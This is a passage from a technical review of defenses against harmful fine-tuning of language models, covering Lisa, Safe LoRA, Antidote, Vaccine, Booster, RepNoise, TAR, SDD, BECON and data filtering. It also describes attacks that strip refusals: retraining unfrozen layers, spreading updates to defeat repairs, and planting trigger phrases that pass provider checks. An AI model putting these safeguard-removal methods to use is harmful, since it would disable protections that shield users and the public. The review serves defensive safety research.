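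They also looked for safety-critical directions, which can involve many weights at once. For each weight matrix W, they found the output directions that matter most on each set of examples. They then isolated this part of the matrix:

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

Πˢ keeps only the main safety directions, and I − Πᵘ removes whatever lies along the main directions for usefulness.

Both searches found that refusals depended on a small part of the model. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights made Llama2-7B-chat answer nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, up from none. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Removing about 2.5% of the directions, fewer than 100 out of 4,096, had a similar effect. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores regardless of their usefulness lowered accuracy to about 0.35, so sparing the useful weights was essential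 to preserving accuracy. Safety and usefulness overlapped less in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, which fits Zong and colleagues' finding that copying MLP weights transfers more refusals.

### The freezing experiment

Wei and colleagues then froze the Llama2-7B-chat weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase after fine-tuning.

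| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

After fine-tuning on 10 examples, freezing weights helped, but the model still answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests with 67% of its weights frozen. After 50 or 100 examples, freezing up to 48% of the weights made no real difference, and freezing 67% lowered the share of harmful requests answered by only five or six percentage points.

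The paper treats this training as an attack, but the Alpaca data is harmless, so freezing failed under conditions close to accidental drift. The rates are surprisingly high given that Guan and colleagues trained the same model on 100 random Alpaca samples and saw no rise in harmfulness. The training settings probably differed, and an answer without a refusal phrase is not always harmful, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the absolute rates.

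The removal experiment shows that refusal depends on certain weights, but freezing them works only if they produce refusals whatever the other weights do. Suppose a model refuses because a refusal signal of 4 exceeds a compliance signal of 1. Deleting the weights behind the refusal signal ends the refusals. Freezing them keeps the refusal signal at 4, but training can still change other weights until the compliance signal reaches 5 and the model complies. In 2024, Wei and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning does something like this by creating alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism.

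### Tests of the new-route explanation

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. The strongest safety-specific change was in the final layers, which indirectly supports DataShield's measurements.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six models from four families on up to 100 harmful questions with answers, then replaced each damaged model's activations at one layer with those of its original. If refusals returned, the layers above could still produce them when given intact input. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, replacing the activations at about layer 15 restored refusals.

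This suggested protecting everything up to that depth. The researchers froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama and the corresponding layers in the other models, then repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Before training, each of the six models refused at least 91% of the test prompts. Afterwards, each refused at most 4%, about the same as without freezing.

In the frozen Llama model, replacing activations at layers 18, 21 or 24 no longer restored refusals, but replacing them at layer 27 or 28 did. The first attack had also changed the upper layers, but the model still refused when those layers received intact activations from the lower layers. With the lower layers frozen, training changed the upper layers in a way that stopped refusals. This is good evidence for Wei and colleagues' explanation, although the method shows only where the damage takes effect, not how the new computation works.

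Freezing did have some benefit on a different measure, since Llama Guard rated the answers less harmful than after unrestricted training on all six models. In OLMo-2-13B, for example, the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, depending on the random seed. Across the six models, the share of answers rated safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these answers included an explicit legal or ethical warning.

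The two OLMo models also kept a substantial share of their refusals when training could change only the last one or two layers. But training only the first four layers cut refusals to 32% or less in all six models. So if a defender freezes only a band of middle layers, an attacker can still reduce refusals by training the layers before it.

SPPFT, a method that Shen Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, freezes such a band of middle layers. In their tests on ordinary instructions and on data containing hidden triggers, it largely preserved refusals. Lee and colleagues froze the published bands in four models and trained the models on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%, no better than when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) points out that freezing also limits how well a model can adapt to a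 new task, which is a drawback for honest users.

### Fine-tuning run by a provider

Freezing safety-relevant parameters works only if the person running the training keeps them frozen. A cooperative user can do this, and so can a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. Someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove the safeguard can train every layer.

A fine-tuning service falls between the two main threat models. The customer may be hostile, but the provider controls training. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of access, in which an attacker can only upload data and observe the outputs, from direct access to the parameters. In the notation used earlier, let D be the uploaded data and A the provider's training procedure. The worst case is then

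max H( A(θ, D) ), over all datasets D that the service accepts.

With open weights, the attacker chooses the training procedure as well as the data. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself only has to make its own procedure safe. It can also limit the number of runs, test each finished model and refuse to serve the ones that fail. However, a model could pass such a test if its harmful behavior depends on a secret phrase, like the one Qi and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Filters that screen individual training examples miss some harmful ones, and examples that look harmless can also weaken refusals.

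Some methods can fail against a hostile customer even when the provider controls training. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on a mixture of task data and harmful examples. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model learned the task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing can therefore help a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but a hostile customer can get around it by adding more.

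### Mixing safety data into training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed *Lisa* for fine-tuning services. The provider alternates between training on its own safety examples and training on the customer's data. In the simplest version of this, if the provider takes few steps on safety data to save money, the weights move far towards fitting the customer's data in each round and the model loses much of the effect of its safety training.

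Lisa therefore adds a penalty for moving far from the point where the previous phase ended. If f is the loss on the safety data, h the loss on the customer's data and w the weights, each round solves two problems in turn:

w̃ₜ₊₁ = argmin f(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − wₜ‖²

wₜ₊₁ = argmin h(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

A larger ρ keeps the weights closer to where they were. By default, each round has 100 steps on safety data and 900 on customer data.

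Huang and colleagues gave Llama2-7B basic safety training, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples to classify the sentiment of film reviews. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 51.6% of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.2% after fine-tuning with Lisa. With 30% harmful data, the figures were 53.6% and 43.6%. Lisa lowered accuracy at the task by about half a percentage point on average.

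With clean data, Lisa made no improvement, giving 34.9% harmful answers compared with 34.6% for ordinary training. Training on safety data alone gave about 34%, so the clean reviews had caused hardly any drift for Lisa to prevent. That 34% rate also means the model was poorly protected before fine-tuning, so the experiment is weak evidence about models with strong safety training.

The distance penalty accounted for most of the benefit. Alternating between the two datasets without the penalty lowered harmful answers by about two points on average. Using the penalty without any safety data lowered them by about 16 points, more than the full method, but task accuracy dropped from 95% to 87%. Staying close to the original weights preserves safety but makes it harder to learn something new. In a test on school math problems with the same model, Lisa lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%.

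Either a provider or a user with suitable safety data has to run Lisa, which adds about 8% to training time. An attacker who has the weights would leave out both the safety data and the penalty.

### Projecting the update

Other methods correct a model after fine-tuning. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed the best known of these in *Safe LoRA*. It requires two versions of the original model, one from before instruction and safety training and one from after. For each layer, the difference between them is

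V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

The method treats V as a record of the directions in which safety training moved the weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA then produces an update ΔW. Safe LoRA calculates a projected version, CΔW, with

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.

If the original and projected updates point in similar enough directions, the method keeps the original. Otherwise it replaces ΔW with CΔW. The similarity threshold determines how many layers change. C is only an approximate projection, because it scales each direction by the square of how far V extends along it instead of keeping some directions and deleting the rest. Parts of the update that overlap least with V therefore shrink the most.

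Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that agrees with V. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a related method, SafeGrad, which acts during training and removes the part of an update that conflicts with a safety objective.

In Hsu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score from 1.058 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 1.055. The researchers had projected every layer, and the repaired model also matched the original's score for conversational ability. The projection may therefore have removed nearly everything the model had learned in fine-tuning, which is not a problem when all the training data is harmful.

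Fine-tuning on a mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples is a harder test, because the defense must reduce harmfulness while preserving the model's ability to summarize. Safe LoRA lowered the harmfulness score from 2.63 to 1.297, while a measure of summary quality fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, Safe LoRA lowered the score from 2.25 to 1.09.

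Independent results are less favorable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested Safe LoRA on four models and four harmless tasks with checkable answers. It usually made models safer but often made them less accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on math problems, the safest settings lowered harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but reduced accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. The most accurate settings lowered harmful answers to 3.2% and kept accuracy at 67.8%. For Qwen-3-8B trained on science questions, the most accurate settings raised harmful answers from 5.7% to 9.7% and reduced accuracy by almost two points.

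These figures depend partly on how the researchers measured harm. Models trained to answer with a single letter sometimes answered harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that one fine-tuned model was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. A company that wants to use Safe LoRA therefore needs to test both safety and accuracy on its own task.

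The theory is also open to doubt. V contains everything that changed between the two versions of the model, including how to follow instructions, so it is at best a rough guide to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the more general assumption that safety has its own directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that updates for an unrelated task may start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety but do not stay perpendicular during training. A defense that fixes the sensitive directions in advance can miss this later movement.

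Anyone with the fine-tuned model and the two original versions can run Safe LoRA without extra data or training. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might get around it. Lee and colleagues tested a similar projection against two such attacks. The projection restored no more refusals than shrinking the whole update by a comparable amount, although against ordinary harmful training it had done better than shrinking.

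### Removing harmful changes after training

*Antidote* (2024), from the same research group as Lisa, addresses the problem that earlier defenses can fail when fine-tuning uses a high learning rate or many passes through the data. A user may need those settings for the model to learn the task. Antidote waits until training has finished, then identifies the weights most responsible for harmful answers and sets them to zero in a single pruning step. The paper reports that this reduces harmful answers while maintaining accuracy on the user's task. The researchers expect the method to work whatever the training settings, because it does not depend on how the harmful weights arose.

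Lee and colleagues' experiments with another repair give reason for caution about Antidote, although they did not test Antidote itself. They broke each fine-tuning update into directions and removed the two largest. After short training runs that changed only attention weights, this brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate. When the harmful training also changed the MLP weights, the repair recovered 74%, and after eight passes through the data instead of three, only 35%. Neither change was designed to defeat the repair, but it recovered nothing when an attacker deliberately spread the update across more directions.

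The defender may not know that such a repair has failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the update, and they set it to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless models. It caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs. Testing the repaired model's answers is a more direct check.

A provider or a careful user can routinely repair a model before deploying it, without changing the training run. But this protects only people who run the repaired copy, and an attacker can keep the unrepaired one.

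### Quantization with a safety objective

Most people who deploy a model compress it anyway, which gives them another chance to protect its refusals. Standard quantization tools try to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible, treating all errors alike. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* adds an objective intended to preserve safety training in particular. Before rounding, the method transforms the weights in a way that leaves the full-precision model's outputs unchanged but alters where rounding errors fall. It chooses the transformation by minimizing

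L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_quant) − α KL(p_pre ‖ p_quant).

KL measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another, where a token is a word or part of a word. The first term pulls the compressed model towards the safety-trained chat model, and the second pushes it away from the pre-trained model, which has had no safety training. For stability, the first term covers only the 500 most likely next tokens, and the second covers the 500 on which the two full-precision models disagree most.

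The experiments measured accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, with both weights and activations compressed to four bits. OSTQuant was the strongest standard method tested.

| Model | Full precision | OSTQuant | With alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The method recovered about half of the loss on Llama 3.1 and most of it on Llama 2, but very little on Qwen2. These gains may be less reliable than they look, because the Llama 3.1 score varied between 58.1 and 60.1 across values of α, with no steady trend, and the table uses the best setting. The test is also multiple-choice, so it measures what a model knows about safety more than whether it refuses.

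The person compressing the model has to run this method, and needs both the pre-trained and chat versions. The method can preserve only the safety that the chat model still has, so if earlier fine-tuning has weakened refusals, the compressed model will keep that weakness.

*Q-realign* is designed for that case. Its creators first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original safe model, which separates activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. They then compress the fine-tuned model, choosing the scaling and clipping of its numbers to minimize

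(1 − y) ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y λ log(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + b))).

W and h are a layer's weights and activations, hats mark the compressed versions, and v and b define the classifier. For harmless requests, y is 0, so the method tries to keep the layer's output unchanged. For harmful requests, y is 1, and the method pushes the activations further to the side the classifier associates with harm, where the original model would have refused.

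The paper compares Q-realign with Lisa and Safe LoRA on Llama2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on Alpaca data containing different shares of harmful examples. The first four columns show the rate of harmful answers, and the last column shows average accuracy on a general knowledge test.

| Method | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.07 | 40.38 | 44.23 | 50.96 | 47.88 |
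| Safe LoRA | 2.50 | 36.73 | 34.03 | 40.96 | 46.74 |
| Lisa | 1.70 | 10.96 | 16.92 | 23.27 | 47.72 |
| Q-realign | 0.77 | 7.88 | 8.65 | 10.97 | 47.19 |

In Q-realign's comparison, Safe LoRA did far worse than in its own paper, and Lisa did better. The models, data and settings differ, and the comparison comes from the paper that introduced Q-realign, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Q-realign's result is still impressive, because the rate of harmful answers rose only slightly as the share of harmful data grew from 5% to 20%. With 10% harmful data, Q-realign also lowered the rate from 67% to 4% in Gemma2-9B and from 60% to 6% in Qwen2.5-7B. A knowledge test would not show whether the compressed models also refuse harmless requests more often.

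Q-realign assumes that fine-tuning blurs the difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the model. Lee and colleagues found that a simple classifier could usually still tell the two apart after harmful training, but also that models with no safety training separate them almost as well. A model can evidently represent the difference without refusing harmful requests. Q-realign may work by moving activations back to where they trigger refusals, even if the fine-tuned model could still distinguish the requests.

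The method takes about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card and does not change the training run. This makes it practical for providers, its intended users, and for individuals who want to repair a model before running it. An attacker who has the weights can skip the method and compress them with a standard tool, so only a safeguard that the developer builds in before release could hinder the attack.

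## Training methods that claim to resist tampering

Several research groups have changed the training a model gets before release, so that later harmful fine-tuning goes slowly, fails or ruins the model.

Some of these methods assume that the attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the uploaded dataset as

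D_user = (1 − p) D_B + p D_H,

where D_B is harmless task data, D_H is harmful data and p is the harmful fraction. Someone who has downloaded the weights can set p to 1 and also choose the learning rate, the number of steps and everything else. A method that works at p = 0.1 under a provider's settings may therefore do little for an open-weight model.

### Preparing a model for customers' data

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, start from an effect they call harmful embedding drift. Fine-tuning on harmful data shifts a model's activations even on the prompts from its safety training. Vaccine exposes the model to such shifts in advance. For each layer, the provider calculates g, the direction in which a change to the activations would most increase the loss on the safety data, and adds a shift of fixed size ρ in that direction:

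δ = ρ g / ‖g‖

The model then learns to give the safe answer despite the shift. This takes two passes through the model per training step instead of one. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) points out that storing a shift for every layer also takes a lot of memory, and explores shifting only some layers.

Vaccine uses only harmful requests paired with safe answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, added harmful answers, which let the provider simulate the attack. If f is the loss on the safety data and h the loss on the harmful answers, Booster minimizes

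f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ].

The bracket measures how much one step of harmful training, of size α, would lower the harmful loss. If one step would lower it from 3.0 to 2.2, the bracket equals 0.8. Booster searches for weights that still produce safe answers but from which a step of the same size would lower the harmful loss by less, perhaps only from 3.0 to 2.9. An attacker who starts from those weights should make slower progress, at least at first.

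Booster needs three gradient calculations per step, but the provider does this training only once, whereas Lisa adds computation to every customer's run. The Booster paper reports average harmful scores up to 17.26% lower than Vaccine's, with similar accuracy on the customer's task. These experiments tested the easier version of the generalization condition, because the provider and the attacker used different harmful examples from the same collection.

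In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with their own, BECON. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples that mixed school math problems with harmful data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers at each fraction of harmful data, and the average math accuracy across all fractions.

| Preparation before fine-tuning | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.25 | Math accuracy |
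|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.05 | 10.68 | 15.59 | 23.94 | 27.85 | 11.30 |
| Vaccine | 1.29 | 7.15 | 13.07 | 23.60 | 29.33 | 11.93 |
| Booster | 1.38 | 1.76 | 2.91 | 9.06 | 13.49 | 16.24 |
| BECON | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 3.72 | 7.06 | 15.57 |

Vaccine helped somewhat when 5% of the data was harmful, but not at all at 20% or more. Booster was much more effective, though its rate of harmful answers still rose almost tenfold as the harmful share of the data increased from 0 to 25%. A survey by Li and colleagues describes the same weakness in perturbation-based defenses generally. Training on clean math data caused hardly any safety drift, so this comparison mostly measures resistance to attacks. Booster and BECON also worked well for honest customers, since their models learned the math task better than the model with ordinary safety training.

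Vaccine acts on activations and Booster on weights, so Akram and colleagues combined them as VaccineBooster. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. Before this attack, every version refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, the Booster version refused five, the Vaccine version three and the combined version two. But an automatic moderation tool rated the combined version's answers least harmful, at 0.315 compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone.

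The researchers suggest that shifting activations makes the content safer, while the weight-based term preserves refusals. But a second run of the combined method with identical settings refused four prompts instead of two, and the difference between two and five refusals out of ten is not statistically significant. The experiment also had no undefended model for comparison. VaccineBooster is meant for data with a small harmful fraction, but the test data was entirely harmful (p = 1), so the experiment did not measure whether a customer could still teach the model a task.

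### RepNoise and the information behind harmful answers

Li and colleagues describe evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. If safety training works this way, the model keeps its ability to give harmful answers, and an attacker only has to remove the wrapper. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the ability itself with a method called RepNoise.

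Their threat model is the one from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, and their goal is weak resistance, so that a successful attack takes more steps than the attacker can afford. Before release, the developer minimizes

ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent.

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, with a minus sign because the developer wants those answers to become less likely. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. Minimizing it at every layer should leave little information about the harmful text that an attacker's training could use.

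Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. A classifier scored the model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The unprotected model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score reached only 0.12 to 0.13. Without the noise term, RepNoise's other two loss terms gave almost no protection, with scores of 0.70 to 0.77. Extra safety training didn't help either, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76. The model could evidently become less likely to give harmful answers while keeping the internal information needed to relearn them quickly.

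RepNoise also resisted training on 351 examples of toxic text. The paper claims only that the defense generalizes to harmful data from the same distribution as the developer's. The claim also does not cover attackers who train at a higher learning rate than the three tested.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a two-stage method that makes the attack part of training. Their threat model assumes an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes attacks through prompts, as well as attackers who could afford a significant fraction of the cost of pre-training, since they could train their own model.

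The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist tampering. To remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers assigned a fixed random vector to each token and trained the model so that its activations on hazardous text pointed along these vectors. They measured the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25%. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 70.5% to 27.3%. This safeguard alone was easy to undo, and accuracy averaged 61.6% after fine-tuning attacks.

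The second stage repeats the following procedure 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along this run, measure a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Average the gradients of that loss and apply them to the weights from before the attack. This is the outer update.
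4. In the same update, include the gradient of a retain loss, which protects general ability.

The weights θ that result should approximately minimize

λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, E_attack is an average over those attacks, and the two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Computing an exact gradient would require differentiating through every step of the simulated attack, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to θ. Even with this shortcut, training involves 750 repetitions of 64 attack steps, or 48,000 steps in total.

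The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximizing entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, than by maximizing the attacker's loss. When they maximized loss, the model learned to produce an enormous loss for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. With the entropy objective, the simulated attacker's loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps.

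The retain loss is

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖² ],

where x is harmless text, L_LM is the usual loss for predicting it, h stands for the model's activations and θ₀ for the weights after the first stage. The squared term penalizes any change in how the model processes harmless text.

The researchers then attacked each finished model in 24 or 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. They varied the data, learning rate, batch size and training algorithm, and tried LoRA. The figures in the table are percentages, except those in the last column. The best alternative is the most resistant of the four other methods they tested.

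| WMDP subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, average | Best alternative after attacks, average | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 7.5 points |

This was far more resistance than the alternatives offered, but the model lost a lot of general knowledge, which affects every user, including those who never fine-tune it. The developer can trade some resistance for general knowledge by lowering λ_TR. In the biology model, lowering it from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised average WMDP accuracy after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

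TAR's training objective averages over simulated attacks, and its main results are also averages, but an attacker would keep whichever of the 26 attack methods works best. The paper reports that resistance varied for LoRA and for some learning rates unlike those used in training.

In one of the paper's experiments, the defense depended heavily on which attacks the developer simulated. When the simulated attacks left out runs that combined harmless and hazardous text, real attacks of that type raised biology accuracy to 58.7%. When the simulations included such runs, accuracy after those attacks was 29.7%. The researchers take this as evidence that a developer can patch weaknesses, but it also suggests that an attack nobody simulated may still work.

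TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts from HarmBench succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 74.5% for a RepNoise model based on Llama 2. Even before any fine-tuning attack, TAR made the model easier to jailbreak, raising the success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%. Its score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

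The researchers later fixed an error that had made the attacks in their tests reuse data orders from training. They then found consistent resistance for 500 steps but variable results by 1,000, as Qi, Wei and colleagues had found in independent tests.

### SDD and the loss of general ability

Under TamperBench's criterion, an attack succeeds only if the model stays useful. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed Self-Degraded Defense (*SDD*) around that condition. It aims to make a model become incompetent when someone trains it to be harmful. Their threat model allows the attacker to retrain the weights with any data and any loss function.

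The method is ordinary fine-tuning on unusual data. Chen and colleagues collected 8,000 harmful requests in 14 categories and paired each one with a good answer to an unrelated question, so a request for help with violence might be paired with instructions for making coffee. They checked each pair with a text-similarity model and replaced any answer that was too close to the request.

Harmful fine-tuning makes a harmful answer more likely and the model's previous answer less likely. The model loses little by unlearning a short refusal, but unlearning a well-written answer should also damage its ability to write well-written answers in general. The paper supports this with a theorem that, under some conditions, general accuracy falls in a simplified model. The theorem doesn't show that a real language model meets those conditions, so the case for SDD depends mainly on the experiments.

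Chen and colleagues attacked Llama2-7b-chat with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose to 50%, 80.3% and 80% without SDD, and stayed at 0% with it. SDD was less effective on the version of Llama 2 without safety training, where the share after the attacks was 15.1% to 21.2% with SDD and 43.3% to 56.7% without it.

The harmful training also damaged general ability, as intended. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 47.04% to 29.33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, the comparison does not include the original model's accuracy after the same harmful training, so it is unclear how much of the fall SDD caused. The attacks also used only harmful examples. A model might keep more of its ability if the training data also included ordinary tasks, as in the mixed datasets that Booster and BECON assume.

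SDD trains a model to give irrelevant answers to dangerous questions, such as a coffee recipe, which would confuse people using a public chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore made a variant that refuses before giving the irrelevant answer. The variant refused explicitly more often than the original model and resisted harmful training about as well as plain SDD.

### BECON and the speed of harmful training

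Nguyen and colleagues built BECON on the mathematics of how fast training can go. Near a set of weights, the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The condition number κ is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, a classical result for gradient descent is

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²,

where θ* is the best solution and θ_t the weights after t steps. If κ is 10, the right-hand side shrinks to less than 0.01% of its starting value in 100 steps. If κ is 10,000, it shrinks by only about 1%. Earlier defenses therefore tried to give the harmful loss a large condition number.

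Nguyen and colleagues point out that this formula is only an upper bound. A large κ allows slow training but doesn't guarantee it, because the loss can still fall quickly if the slope at the starting point is steep. They derive lower bounds that depend on both κ and the size of the gradient. BECON accordingly minimizes

L_align + λ₁ L_plateau + λ₂ L_cn-min − λ₃ L_cn-max.

L_align is the loss on ordinary safety data. L_plateau closely resembles Booster's bracketed term, since it penalizes any drop in the harmful loss after one simulated step, which in effect makes the slope small. The last two terms widen the gap between the sharpest and gentlest curvature. Measuring curvature directly is impractical for a large model, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into groups and uses the largest and smallest group gradients as proxies.

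On the math task with 20% harmful data, most of the protection came from the plateau term, which alone lowered harmful answers from 23.94% to 10.40%. The curvature terms alone lowered them to 20.13%, and all the terms together lowered them to 3.72%.

BECON is also meant for open weights, where the whole training set can be harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B after different numbers of passes through such data.

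| Method | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 50.64 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |
| RepNoise | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |

BECON was by far the best against short attacks, but RepNoise was better at 20 passes. Higher learning rates also weakened the defences. RepNoise allowed only 9.63% harmful answers at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ but 54.51% at 10⁻⁴, just above the highest learning rate tested in its own paper. Under the settings an attacker would choose, those that produced the most harmful answers for each method, the figures were 56.08% for TAR and RepNoise and 54.79% for BECON, so the three are practically equal by that measure.

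The researchers conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it." Their theory predicts this, because the bounds weaken as the attacker takes more or larger steps. The proofs also assume a simpler loss and training procedure than those used for real language models. The delay may still deter someone with a very small budget, although extra training steps are cheap.

BECON can also make removed knowledge harder to restore. Nguyen and colleagues used a standard method to suppress the biology knowledge that WMDP measures in another model, Zephyr-7B, then retrained the model on some of the removed material. After three passes of retraining, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with the standard method alone, but stayed at 26% when BECON was added. With 60 retraining samples, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

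### Deep Ignorance and knowledge that was never there

The methods described so far start from a model that has already learned harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed that material from the training data before pre-training. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, not just undo its refusal training or bring back suppressed knowledge.

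The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searches every document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those that seem to contain hazardous knowledge. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which is 8.42% of the pre-training data.

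O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the training data. WMDP's biology section was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested their own models without showing the options. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on hazardous biology, but about as well on general knowledge and common sense.

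The attacks consisted of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models protected after training. According to the paper, fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer, so this is more than a tenfold improvement.

The attack was still small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect data to be the main constraint on attackers, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than this relatively harmless substitute. This constraint is plausible for an individual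 but less so for a group with its own experts, and it disappears once someone shares a suitable dataset.

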